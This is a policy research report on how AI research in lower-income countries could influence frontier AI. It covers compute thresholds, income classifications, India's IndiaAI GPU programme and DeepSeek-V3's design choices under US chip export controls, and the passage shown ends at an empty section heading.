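# How AI research in developing regions could shape the design and governance of advanced AI

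## What would it mean for developing regions to shape advanced AI?

A small number of companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China, build the world's most capable AI models. Private investment is even more uneven. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Most research on AI and poorer countries starts from this imbalance and examines how the technology will affect people there. But people there could also influence the technology. They work on AI with less money and fewer chips, under different laws, and in languages and cultures that the leading companies know poorly. Those conditions might lead them to develop methods, tests or rules that the leading companies and governments then adopt.

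The models in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can handle many unrelated tasks, such as summarising a contract and debugging a program. Because the definition depends on capability, the set of frontier models changes every few months.

Lawmakers have preferred to define frontier models by the amount of computing used to train them. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide to the state's 2025 statute, explains that the act covers general, adaptable models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A numerical threshold is easier to enforce than a judgement about capability, but it becomes outdated, and the National Law Review notes that a state agency must review the definitions every year. They already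 need review, because Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models his company, Anthropic, released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Since June Anthropic has recommended a threshold ten times lower, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. A compute threshold could also miss advanced models from developing regions, since a developer short of chips could build one of the best models in the world with too little computing for the law to cover it.

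### How developers make a frontier model

Developers build advanced AI in a sequence of stages that overlap in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes these stages and the resources each one uses.

To build an advanced AI model, company staff and hired data workers first collect text, images and audio from across the internet, clean them, remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful material. The developer sets the filters, within whatever copyright and privacy law applies, and so largely determines which languages and sources the model is well trained on.

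The next step is pre-training, the first long pass over the data. The model works through billions or trillions of examples, and when it makes mistakes, the training algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Acquiring everything needed to develop a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A company's leadership decides whether to start such a run, but it can't proceed without the chips, so chip suppliers and the governments that license chip exports also have a say.

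Pre-training produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but is not yet much use as an assistant. Post-training teaches it how to answer and what to refuse. In one common method, people rate the model's answers and an algorithm reinforces the kind they prefer. In another, used for mathematics and code, a program checks whether the answer is right. Post-training needs less computing than pre-training but a lot of human labour, although developers increasingly substitute artificial data for people. Raters can live anywhere, but they follow the developer's instructions, so their own sense of what is rude or dangerous affects their ratings only where those instructions leave room for judgment.

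Distillation, a cheaper form of post-training, is useful to developers with small budgets. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation spreads capabilities to people who could never pay for the original training run, but it can't directly advance the frontier because it needs a better model to copy. A developer in a poorer country can therefore catch up a long way without changing how frontier models work.

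Between rounds of post-training, developers run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, tends to do, or does in use. They repeat this until the results meet their own specification. Outside evaluators get access on the company's terms. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative. An evaluator in Nairobi or Dhaka is unlikely to get better terms.

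Finally, the developer builds the model into a product, with a chat window, filters against harmful requests and perhaps access to the web, and decides how to release it. A closed model stays on the company's servers, and customers reach it over the internet. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it and adapt it, and the developer can't recall it. After release, companies also update their systems based on how people use them. Most people outside the rich countries first take part at this stage, as users, with no control over what the developer does with their feedback.

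### Which countries count

The World Bank sorts countries each July by gross national income per person in the previous year. Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) lists the current upper limits as $1,175 for low income, $4,635 for lower-middle income and $14,375 for upper-middle income. Countries above that are high income. In this report, "lower-income country" means a country in any of the bottom three groups, and "developing region" means a region made up mainly of such countries.

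China and Brazil are upper-middle-income countries, and India and Kenya are lower-middle-income, according to *World Bank Data Country Classifications July 2026* (2026), a list kept by ACPE, a US accreditor of pharmacy schools. The list's groupings predate the latest revision, but that revision reclassified only six countries, and the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) shows that none of these four was among them.

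Income groups are a crude measure for a question about AI. Togo rose a group this year mainly because a census cut its population estimate by 11.7%, which raised income per head. Jordan rose because its statisticians found that its economy was nearly 10% larger than they had thought. Our World in Data's *How does the World Bank classify countries by income?* also notes that averages hide how a country distributes its income, and the classification puts a well-funded laboratory in Bangalore in the same group as a village clinic in Bihar.

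China fits this income-based classification least well. Its income per person was $14,230, just below the $14,375 threshold for the high-income group, according to Human Progress' *China Nearly Enters the World Bank's High-Income Group*. A slight rise in income would move the only serious rival to the American AI industry out of the lower-income groups without any change in its laboratories.

Researchers who write about AI and poorer countries mostly use labels other than "developing regions". The best known is "Global South", a political name for Africa, Latin America and most of Asia, though researchers disagree about exactly which countries it includes. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, prefer "Global Majority", by which they mean countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation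 and whose communities have been racialised as ethnic minorities. China is in one of these regions, but they call it "a notable exception" to the concentration of AI resources in the West.

*Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) names India, Singapore and Brazil as Global South countries that could influence whether advanced AI leads to catastrophe. It groups China with the United States and Europe, which already get the attention. Abungu, Malonza and Adan all belong to the ILINA Program, an AI safety research programme based in Nairobi. In 2025, ILINA invited applicants for research fellowships to study the Global South, which it defined as excluding China and the "Asian Tigers" (Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan). This definition excluded Singapore, one of the leading examples in the 2023 paper, although the same small organisation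 was working on much the same problem.

Cai and Guan, who work at Fudan University in Shanghai, define the Global South as the countries in non-core positions in the AI value chain, infrastructure supply and rule-making, regardless of income or geography. Their definition includes Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, all rich, with caveats about how representative they are. This is a reasonable way to study dependence, but it is nearly circular for studying influence, since a country that began to shape frontier AI would also begin to leave the group.

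| Definition | Basis | China | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank's three lower groups | Income per person | In, by $145 | Out |
| Okolo and Raji | Region, marginalisation, racialisation | In by region, as an exception | Unclear |
| Abungu and colleagues | Conventional usage | Out | In |
| ILINA, 2025 | Conventional usage with named exclusions | Out | Out |
| Cai and Guan | Position in the AI economy | Out, as a leading power | In, with caveats |

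India, Brazil and Kenya count as developing under any of these definitions, but the choice of whether to include China can reverse a conclusion. Okolo and Raji report that China holds 69.7% of AI patents and the United States 14.2%. A lower-income country therefore already dominates that measure if China is included. Otherwise, lower-income countries hold only part of the remaining 16.1%, which they share with Europe, Japan, South Korea and other rich countries.

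This report includes China as a contested case because it is the clearest example of a country with a large AI industry and restricted access to the best chips. But China is very unusual, and its experience should not be taken to represent more than a hundred other countries. Wherever China comes up, the report notes that its inclusion is contested, so that readers who reject it can disregard that evidence. Singapore and the Gulf states are high-income, so the report does not treat evidence from them as evidence about lower-income countries.

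### From local conditions to frontier models

Because the company makes the decisions at nearly every stage, outsiders can influence them only through something the company wants or something a government can make it do.

Researchers who lack chips, money or reliable connections have reason to find methods that use less of them. Some train on small datasets because they work in low-resource languages, which have little digital text or labelled data. Others fit models onto edge devices, the phones and small computers that can run a model without a data centre. If such a method also saves a rich company money, the company has reason to use it, and published papers and open weights let it do so without asking. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is the obvious candidate for an example, though the case is contested. However, a method that is invaluable to someone with eight chips can be pointless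 to someone with a hundred thousand. Scarcity may also stop people from doing the research.

Governments can act more directly through law, by requiring a company to change its product as a condition of doing business in the country. The company may then make the change everywhere if that costs less than running two versions. Legal scholars call the European version of this the "Brussels Effect", and Okolo and Raji describe EU standards spreading abroad in this way. It is uncertain whether a country with a smaller or poorer market can have the same effect, since a company can also respond by withholding the product. Governments can also use their vote in international negotiations and their authority over data centres and data workers on their territory. Much of the case that Abungu and colleagues make is based on that authority.

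Culture has the most ways to influence advanced AI, but its influence is probably the hardest to trace. It can reach a model through the text in the training data, through raters, through tests that outsiders write, and through what users do with the product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that current systems underperform in languages less common in their training data, so there is room for this influence. A good test in such a language might reveal a failure the developer had missed, and the developer might then collect new data or change its post-training. Culture can also enter through policy. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy, as Okolo and Raji describe it, treats risks to African values as a separate category, which the EU's classification does not do. This difference would affect frontier AI only if someone who builds or regulates frontier models acted on it.

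### Origin, uptake and attribution

A claim that a developing region has shaped advanced AI needs evidence on three points. The first is where the idea began. This can be hard to settle because researchers move. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI talent migrates abroad. An idea's origin depends on where people did the work and which local conditions they were responding to, so an Indian engineer's idea at a California laboratory does not count as Indian merely because of her nationality.

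Uptake means that the people who build or govern frontier models have used the method, test or rule. Praise at a conference and wide use within the country where the idea began don't count, even if that use does a lot of good.

Attribution is evidence that the uptake happened because of the work or rule in question and would not have happened anyway. This evidence might be a developer's stated reasons for a change, a product change that comes soon after a law takes effect and only where the law applies, or a treaty's drafting history that shows which delegation proposed a clause. Rules are easier to trace than methods because a statute has a public text and a training recipe usually doesn't. Anthropic acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". A missing attribution can therefore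 mean either that there was no influence or that nobody outside the company can see it. This report classifies such cases as uptake without attribution, whichever explanation seems more likely.

The third point can fail even when the first two hold. Suppose engineers at a university in Lusaka, whose connection drops several times a day, publish code that lets a phone answer easy questions itself and send only the hard ones to a data centre. A frontier developer then releases an assistant that runs on their code and credits them in the documentation. The idea began in Zambia and a frontier developer took it up. But leaked planning notes later show that the developer's own engineers had already finished an equivalent program to cut the electricity bill, and switched to the Lusaka code because it was tidier. Without the Lusaka code, the assistant would have worked the same way and come out on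 the same day. Almost anyone who hadn't seen the notes would have counted this as influence.

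## How much AI research is done in lower-income countries?

China publishes more AI papers than any other country, and India now publishes slightly more than the United States. Most other lower-income countries publish few, and India is much closer to them than to China in chips and patents. A combined total would mostly reflect China's output, so the table below lists China separately.

The figures on models, papers and patents come from Stanford HAI's yearly statistical survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* provides the author counts for NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference. The chip shares come from *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research institute that uses customs records to estimate where AI chips end up.

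| Measure | United States | China | India | Other lower-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | Not listed | Not listed |
| AI papers, 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% | 7.6% | Sub-Saharan Africa 0.8%; Latin America and the Caribbean 1.2% |
| 100 most-cited AI papers, 2024 | 46 | 41 | 4 | Not listed |
| NeurIPS authors, 2025 | 9,058 | 12,046 | Under 455 | Under 455 each |
| AI patents granted, 2024 | 12.1% | 74.2% | 0.4% | Part of 10.4% |
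| AI computing power since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | Part of 18% | Part of 18% |

The remainders in the last two rows also include rich countries, such as Japan and South Korea.

### What the counts miss

Epoch's staff choose the notable models by hand, looking for record results, historical importance or heavy citation, so a modest model that works well on a cheap phone would probably not be included. Stanford HAI's chart covers only selected places, so India's absence doesn't mean it produced no notable models. But the places listed account for up to 89 of the year's 95 models, leaving few for the rest of the world.

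Paper counts are less complete. Stanford HAI could not assign a country to 39% of the 2024 papers, and it counts only papers in English, so India's narrow lead over the United States could easily be an artefact. Paper counts also measure work that now rarely produces leading models. Universities wrote 68% of the papers whose origin is known, but they released one notable model in 2025, while industry released 87. The count still matters here because companies can adopt methods from papers.

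Counting by institution can also hide who did the work. *The African Languages Lab* (Wang, Ajibola et al., 2025) describes a large effort to collect text and speech in African languages. Only one of its twenty authors lists an African institution, the University of Cape Coast in Ghana. Most of the others work or study at American universities.

Patents may be the least useful measure for this question because they miss methods that researchers publish openly without patenting. They also vary widely in influence. 44% of China's AI patents have never been cited by a later patent, compared with 19% of American ones, although inventors everywhere tend to cite inventors from their own country.

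Paper Copilot lists only the top eight countries at NeurIPS, and none is in South Asia, Africa or Latin America. Australia has the fewest authors of the eight, with 455. *Countries Contributing to ICLR 2025*, a blogger's count on jmsallan.netlify.app for another leading conference, shows almost no contributions from Africa or South America. Both counts omit work that researchers present at regional meetings or never submit to a conference.

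A country's share of AI chips depends on whether one counts by location, ownership or use. About 10% of the computing power acquired since 2022 ended up in China, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025. China's share is about 18% by number of chips, according to 何's Taiwanese news article *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026), but many of those chips are weaker models, partly because of export controls. A machine's location also doesn't determine who uses it, since many owners rent theirs out over the internet (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025), so a student in Accra can train a model on machines in Virginia if she can pay for them.

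### What limits the work

In an Indian government tender in May 2025, the lowest bid to rent out an Nvidia H100, a standard chip for training large models, was ₹134 (about $1.60) an hour on a one-month contract, according to veda.ng, a personal site that checks India's AI programme against official records. At that rate, renting eight H100s for a month would cost about $9,000 before any subsidy, nearly twice the World Bank's upper limit on annual income per person for a lower-middle-income country.

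A laboratory that owns its chips also needs reliable power. Based on Stanford HAI's totals, each H100 or equivalent uses about 1.7 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, so a cluster of 4,096 draws about 7 megawatts continuously. The largest training runs have needed more than 100 megawatts. When the power fails, a training run loses any progress since its last saved state, so a laboratory on an unreliable grid also has to buy generators or batteries.

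Okolo and Raji cite 2024 figures from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, that put internet access at 27% of people in low-income countries, 37% in Africa and 67% worldwide. University researchers are more likely than most to be online, so low access may hinder them more by limiting their data than by keeping them offline, since people without access add nothing to the digital text from which models learn. Poor schooling reduces the number of potential researchers long before university. Around 70% of children in low- and middle-income countries can't read a simple text by the age of ten, and many of the universities that do teach AI lack computing equipment and specialised staff.

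Okolo and Raji also blame emigration, because technology companies in richer countries can pay more. In more recent data, Stanford HAI counts 50,460 leading AI authors and inventors in India in 2025, second only to the United States in a dataset that omits China and Africa. India had the largest net loss of any country covered, but this averaged only about 17 people a month, or roughly 0.4% of its pool over a year. The United States' net gain fell from about 325 people a month in 2022 to 26. These figures probably understate India's loss because they identify people by their published work, so someone who left for a doctorate in the United States before publishing would first be counted there. Fewer than a fifth of those counted in India or Brazil have a PhD, compared with 42% in the United States.

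### Public computing programmes

India has made the best-documented attempt to add capacity. In March 2024 its cabinet approved ₹103.7 billion, about $1.25 billion, for the five-year IndiaAI Mission. The first two tender rounds approved 34,333 GPUs, the type of chip that includes the H100, and suppliers had installed about 17,300 by June 2025, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*. Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026) reports that a minister told parliament the total was 38,231 by March 2026.

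Private cloud companies own most of these chips. The mission connects them with approved users and pays about 40% of the bill, according to press accounts. Officially, the GPUs are "onboarded", which does not mean that anyone is using them. A letter from the mission to its suppliers, which The Economic Times reported and veda.ng cites, listed 33,099 GPUs as committed, 12,638 as assigned to users and 7,418 as in use, or 22% of those committed. By February 2026, the mission's managers had received only ₹4.0 billion, 3.9% of the approved sum.

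Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, published in October 2026, also finds that India's domestic computing capacity is severely underused, despite the subsidised rates. One reason may be the price, since the advertised ₹65 an hour buys an entry-level chip and an H100 costs more than twice as much. Takshashila, an Indian think tank, warned in 2025 that the eligibility rules would deter users. The number of chips in the pool does not currently seem to be limiting Indian researchers, but the government is adding more. *MeitY adds 24,000 GPUs to strengthen AI innovation*, a trade-press report, puts the new total at 62,000 and the eventual target at 200,000, although a Digital India page last updated in November 2026 still gives a little over 38,000.

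Other countries' projects are at an earlier stage. Mexico's government announced in November 2025 that it would build a public supercomputer, Coatlicue, over about two years. Cassava Technologies, an African data-centre and telecommunications company, announced in March 2025 that it would install Nvidia chips in South Africa and then in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. Given India's experience, it would be unwise to count either project as research capacity until usage figures are available.

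Africa's research communities have spent much less and achieved more. Masakhane, a volunteer network for African languages, has more than 3,000 members on its Slack workspace, according to Wang and colleagues. The Deep Learning Indaba brings together and trains machine-learning researchers from across the continent, and the African Languages Lab has mentored fifteen early-career researchers. These groups supply some of the people needed to put chips to use, though not the chips themselves.

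### What a month of computing could train

The largest allocation reported from India's pool went to Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru: 4,096 H100s for six months. At best an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training, and a well-run job might achieve 40% of that. Thirty days is 2.59 million seconds, so in one month the cluster could perform

4,096 × (4 × 10^14) × (2.59 × 10^6) ≈ 4.2 × 10^24 operations.

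Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable weight) for each token (a word or part of a word) it reads. A month would therefore be enough to train a 32-billion-parameter model on about 22 trillion tokens. Stanford HAI reports that leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, so this would be a serious medium-sized model.

Few developers of frontier models now publish their training figures, but Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024. Sarvam's cluster would need nine months to match that and about two years to reach 10^26, the threshold in California's law, though according to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that his company, Anthropic, released in 2026 took fewer operations than that. On computing alone, one Indian start-up is not absurdly far from being able to complete a frontier-scale run. But developing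 a frontier model also requires experiments before the final run, and staff who know which experiments to try.

A university group might more realistically have eight H100s, which would need about 380 years to match Meta's run. They would take a year to reach 10^23 operations, which Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) gives as the level above which Epoch tracks models as large-scale.

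Eight H100s are enough for some research, though. Wang and colleagues assembled what they describe as the largest validated collection of African-language data, with 19 billion tokens of text in 40 languages. Eight H100s could train a 32-billion-parameter model on one pass through all of it in about two weeks, so developers working in those languages run out of text long before they run out of computing power.

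### Who pays, and for what

The Indian government pays for much of the country's public AI effort, and the budget favours industry. The IndiaAI Mission set aside ₹19.4 billion to finance start-ups and roughly a hundredth as much, about 0.2% of its total budget, for "safe and trusted AI", the heading that covers work on risks. The mission had received about $45 million by February, while the American companies Amazon and Microsoft have announced cloud and AI investments in India worth tens of billions of dollars.

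Much of the money for African language research comes from abroad. Wang and colleagues credit the Lacuna Fund, whose founders include the Rockefeller Foundation, Google's charitable arm and Canada's development research agency. They also credit AI4D, a programme funded by Canadian and Swedish aid, and projects run by Meta and the Mozilla Foundation. These funders have mostly paid for datasets, speech recordings, benchmarks and translation models. A researcher in Kampala has several places to apply for money to record Luganda speech, but probably few for work on cheaper ways to pre-train large models.

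Many African researchers would choose language work anyway, so funders haven't necessarily pushed them into it. There is also relatively little research on African languages. Wang and colleagues searched four academic databases for papers on multilingual language models and found between 20 and 70 on the world's ten biggest languages for every one on Africa's ten biggest. Google Scholar had 1,980 papers for Hindi, 617 for Swahili and 20 for Fula, a language spoken across West Africa.

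## Does a shortage of chips change how models are built?

In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the British economist John Hicks proposed that when one input to production becomes more expensive relative to the others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. If farm wages rise faster than the price of machinery, for example, more people will try to build a better harvester. Economists call this induced innovation. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that developers who find chips unusually expensive or hard to get will develop methods that need fewer of them.

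The Australian economist Wilfred Salter objected in 1960 that high wages give a firm no special reason to save labour rather than materials, because it wants to reduce its total costs and a saving on either does that. One reply is that the same percentage saving is worth more on a larger cost.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes unusually detailed accounts of how it builds its open-weight models, is the best-documented test of the idea in AI. China is a contested example, and DeepSeek has far more chips than almost anyone in Kenya or India. According to *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary from the American policy research institute RAND, DeepSeek ran Asia's first cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100s. India's whole public pool had fewer GPUs in use, though the A100 is an older chip. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 newer chips in about two months.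 A university group with eight H100s would need about 40 years. DeepSeek's experience is therefore good evidence about well-funded companies with fewer or worse chips than their rivals, but weak evidence about groups with hardly any.

### Designing around a slower link

In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 that complied with the limits. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), Zhao, Deng and colleagues at DeepSeek explain how the company designed V3 around this chip.

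The H800 matches the H100 on the arithmetic that AI training needs. Its main weakness is the link between chips in the same machine, which Nvidia cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second, counting both directions. This matters because V3 is far too large for one chip, so DeepSeek had to spread it over many, and chips that share a model constantly exchange intermediate results. Each of DeepSeek's machines held eight H800s. In practice, a chip could send about 160 gigabytes a second to the others in its machine and about 40 over the network to other machines.

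The slower link made tensor parallelism, a standard technique, a poor choice. Tensor parallelism splits each large calculation between several chips, which must then combine their partial results in every layer of the model. DeepSeek avoided it in training and instead gave different layers to different chips. Its engineers also wrote a scheduling program, DualPipe, that lets a chip work on one batch of data while it exchanges the results of another.

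The link speeds also affected the model itself. V3 is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters to process each token, whereas an ordinary "dense" model uses all of them. Most of V3's parameters are in separate blocks called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few experts for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, or 5.5%, on any one token. Zhao and colleagues put the training computation at about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B. Over V3's 14.8 trillion tokens of training text, that comes to 3.7 × 10^24 operations, about a tenth of Meta's run.

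The drawback is the network traffic between machines. In most layers, V3's router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, and DeepSeek spread the experts evenly over eight machines. If a token's eight experts were all on different machines, the network would have to carry eight copies of the token. Each copy is a list of about 7,000 numbers, which take one byte each on the way out and two on the way back, for a total of roughly 21 kilobytes.

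DeepSeek reduced this traffic in two ways. When several of a token's experts share a machine, the network carries one copy there and the faster internal link passes it on. The engineers also limited the router to experts on at most four machines. In the worst case, the traffic for one token in one layer falls by half:

8 copies × 21 KB = 168 KB

4 copies × 21 KB = 84 KB

The average saving from the limit is smaller. If the router picked experts at random, a token's eight experts would be on about 5.3 machines on average, so sharing one copy per machine would already cut the number of copies from 8 to 5.3. Restricting the choice to four machines lowers the average to about 3.6, a further saving of roughly a third. But the router sometimes has to skip an expert it would otherwise have picked.

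These workarounds used some of the computing power they were meant to save. During training, up to 20 of the H800's 132 processing units handled communication instead of calculation. The team also devised a number format that would have compressed the traffic further and was more accurate in tests than standard eight-bit formats. DeepSeek left it out because converting numbers into it and back could add 50% to 100% to the communication time.

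### Which choices the export rules explain

Zhao and colleagues attribute only some of V3's design to the restricted chip.

| Design choice | What it saves | Connection to the H800 |
|---|---|---|
| No tensor parallelism in training | Traffic inside a machine | Direct: the team gives the slow link as its reason |
| Four-machine limit | Traffic between machines | Partial: fitted to the H800's link speeds, but useful on an H100 too |
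| Overlapping calculation with communication | Waiting time | Partial: a response to the H800 that helps on any large cluster |
| Mixture of experts | Calculation | None stated |
| Eight-bit arithmetic | Memory and calculation | None stated |
| Compressed attention | Memory when the model is in use | None stated |

The four-machine limit is the best known of these choices, but the export rules explain less of it than they seem to. The limit helps because links inside a machine are faster than links between machines, by about four to one on the H800. On an H100, with its full internal link and the same network cards, the ratio would be nine to one, so an engineer would have at least as much reason to keep traffic inside the machine. Zhao and colleagues describe the eight fast network cards in each machine as compensation for the slow internal link, but Nvidia's standard H100 server also has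 eight cards of the same speed. The clearest effect of the rules is the decision to avoid tensor parallelism, which changed how DeepSeek trained the model but not the model itself.

Compressed attention would appeal to any company that serves a language model to customers, because it reduces the memory each conversation needs. To generate each word, a model uses information about every earlier token in the conversation, and it stores a set of numbers for each token to avoid recomputing them. DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, compresses those numbers into one short list and stores only that list. DeepSeek-V3 needs 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. A document of 100,000 tokens therefore takes up 7 gigabytes with V3 and 52 with Llama, while an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory in total.

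Eight-bit arithmetic uses half as much memory per number as the usual 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's software had supported eight-bit training for some time, but Zhao and colleagues know of no large open model that used it before DeepSeek-V3. In DeepSeek's tests, it reduced accuracy by less than 0.25%.

The largest saving in computation came from the mixture-of-experts design, which DeepSeek didn't invent. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) presents V3's version as a refinement of earlier designs such as GShard, which came from Google, a company with more AI chips than almost any other. DeepSeek's contribution was to use many small experts in place of a few large ones, keep one expert active for every token, and find a better way to share the work evenly among the rest.

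DeepSeek was also limited in the number of chips it had, but the effect of this on its designs is harder to trace. Its network could have connected 16,384 GPUs, but "due to policy and regulatory constraints" the company installed just over 2,000. With so few, every saving matters more, including savings that any developer would welcome. The shortage may therefore also have encouraged the last three choices in the table, although DeepSeek's papers don't establish that it did.

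### What the $5.6 million figure covers

DeepSeek's technical report puts the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, and newspapers around the world repeated the figure as the price of building a frontier model. It comes from a single multiplication:

2.788 million GPU-hours × $2 per hour = $5.576 million

Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours. Extending the length of text the model can handle took another 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. The $2 is an assumed rental price for an H800.

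The report states that the total leaves out earlier research and trial runs. That work was substantial and included testing eight-bit arithmetic on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters before the team used it in V3. The total also excludes the development of R1, another DeepSeek model, from which the company distilled reasoning ability into V3 during post-training. It doesn't cover salaries or equipment purchases either. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the network alone costs about $4,400 per chip. At that rate, connecting 2,048 chips would cost about $9 million, well above the total for training.

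The figure is plausible, though, as the price of a final training run, and at least one company in India could do such a run. Sarvam AI's allocation of 4,096 H100s could supply in 28 days the 2.788 million GPU-hours that V3 used. Those hours would cost about $4.5 million at the ₹134 an hour that an Indian supplier bid in 2025.

### Does scarcity make developers more efficient?

Five weeks after V3's release, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls had backfired. It reasoned that engineers with almost unlimited computing power feel little pressure to use it well, while Chinese engineers couldn't win by adding more chips and so worked on efficiency instead. It concluded that "scarcity fosters innovation". John Bansemer and Kyle Miller of CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, are more cautious, saying that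 limited computing power "likely catalysed some of these innovations", such as memory management and the use of synthetic data.

RAND rejects the argument that having less computing leads to better innovation. Its commentary notes that American companies also work constantly on efficiency, and that over twelve years better algorithms had halved the computing needed for a given result about every eight months. DeepSeek bought its A100 chips before the export controls began, then trained V3 on a chip that the first version of the rules had allowed by mistake and that the US government banned in October 2023. RAND also argues that scarcity limits the experiments through which researchers discover efficient methods, and that small start-ups would lead the field if scarcity helped innovation.

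That last point is weaker than it looks, since start-ups also lack staff, data and customers. A shortage of chips could help a company with efficiency and still leave it behind overall.

The comparison with Llama offers some support for Brookings. DeepSeek's V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B, matched or beat it on most published tests, and took a tenth of the computing to train. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, five months of progress should cut the computing needed by about half, so DeepSeek was well ahead of the trend, at least compared with Meta. But Meta knew about mixtures of experts. It chose a dense model because dense models are more stable to train, and it had enough chips to train one. Scarcity seems to have made DeepSeek quicker to adopt and refine a known method,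 a more modest effect than Hicks described.

Meta may also be the wrong company to compare with. The leading closed laboratories don't publish their designs, but what they disclose suggests that they pursue efficiency just as hard. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. His colleague Sam McCandlish, quoted in 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), credits better algorithms with much of the recent improvement and says they let models do more with the same computing power or less. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical pre-training results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The later training behind those gains also takes computing power, so the gains don't come from efficiency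 alone.

Epoch AI (2026) gives more weight to hardware. It finds that the computing power behind frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and describes AI progress as "dominated by scale". The two accounts disagree about how much algorithms matter compared with chips, but neither suggests that companies with many chips neglect their algorithms.

This evidence is consistent with Hicks's theory of induced innovation, because Anthropic is short of chips too. Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a company that could use ten times as many chips as it has will look for savings whether or not a government restricts its supply. Scarcity may well lead to innovation in both San Francisco and Hangzhou. The evidence does count against the narrower claim that export controls gave Chinese engineers an incentive their American rivals lacked.

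### What scarcity does to experiments

Researchers find efficient methods by trying many ideas and discarding most of them, and the number they can try depends on how many chips they have. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100 chips. If all of it could work on one job, it would finish the final training run for DeepSeek's V3 in under two hours. DeepSeek's engineers had too few chips to test each technique on a full-sized model. They tried each one on small models, adjusted it briefly at larger scale, and then committed to a single full-sized run.

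Small tests can mislead because the benefit of some methods grows with the size of the training run. Such methods may bring little or no gain at small scale (Davidson, 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is an example. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives estimates of its efficiency relative to the older design it replaced. The Transformer was 6 times as efficient in a training run of about 10^15 operations and 28 times as efficient at 10^17. The estimate for the scale at which its inventors introduced it in 2017 is 91 times, but this figure is an extrapolation.

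A laboratory with eight chips would have noticed a sixfold gain, but it could easily miss a method that saves 5% in a small run and 75% in a large one. It might discard the idea a frontier developer would most want. This is a serious reason to doubt that scarcity in poorer countries will produce better ways to train the largest models.

Research on training data is more promising. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of yearly model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs took 10^19 operations each, which eight H100s could complete in under an hour. A university in Nairobi could therefore afford to repeat the work and test new ways of filtering text. However, Patel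 and Han measured the gains on fairly easy tests, and the relative gains from data and design may differ at frontier scale.

### The November 2026 controls

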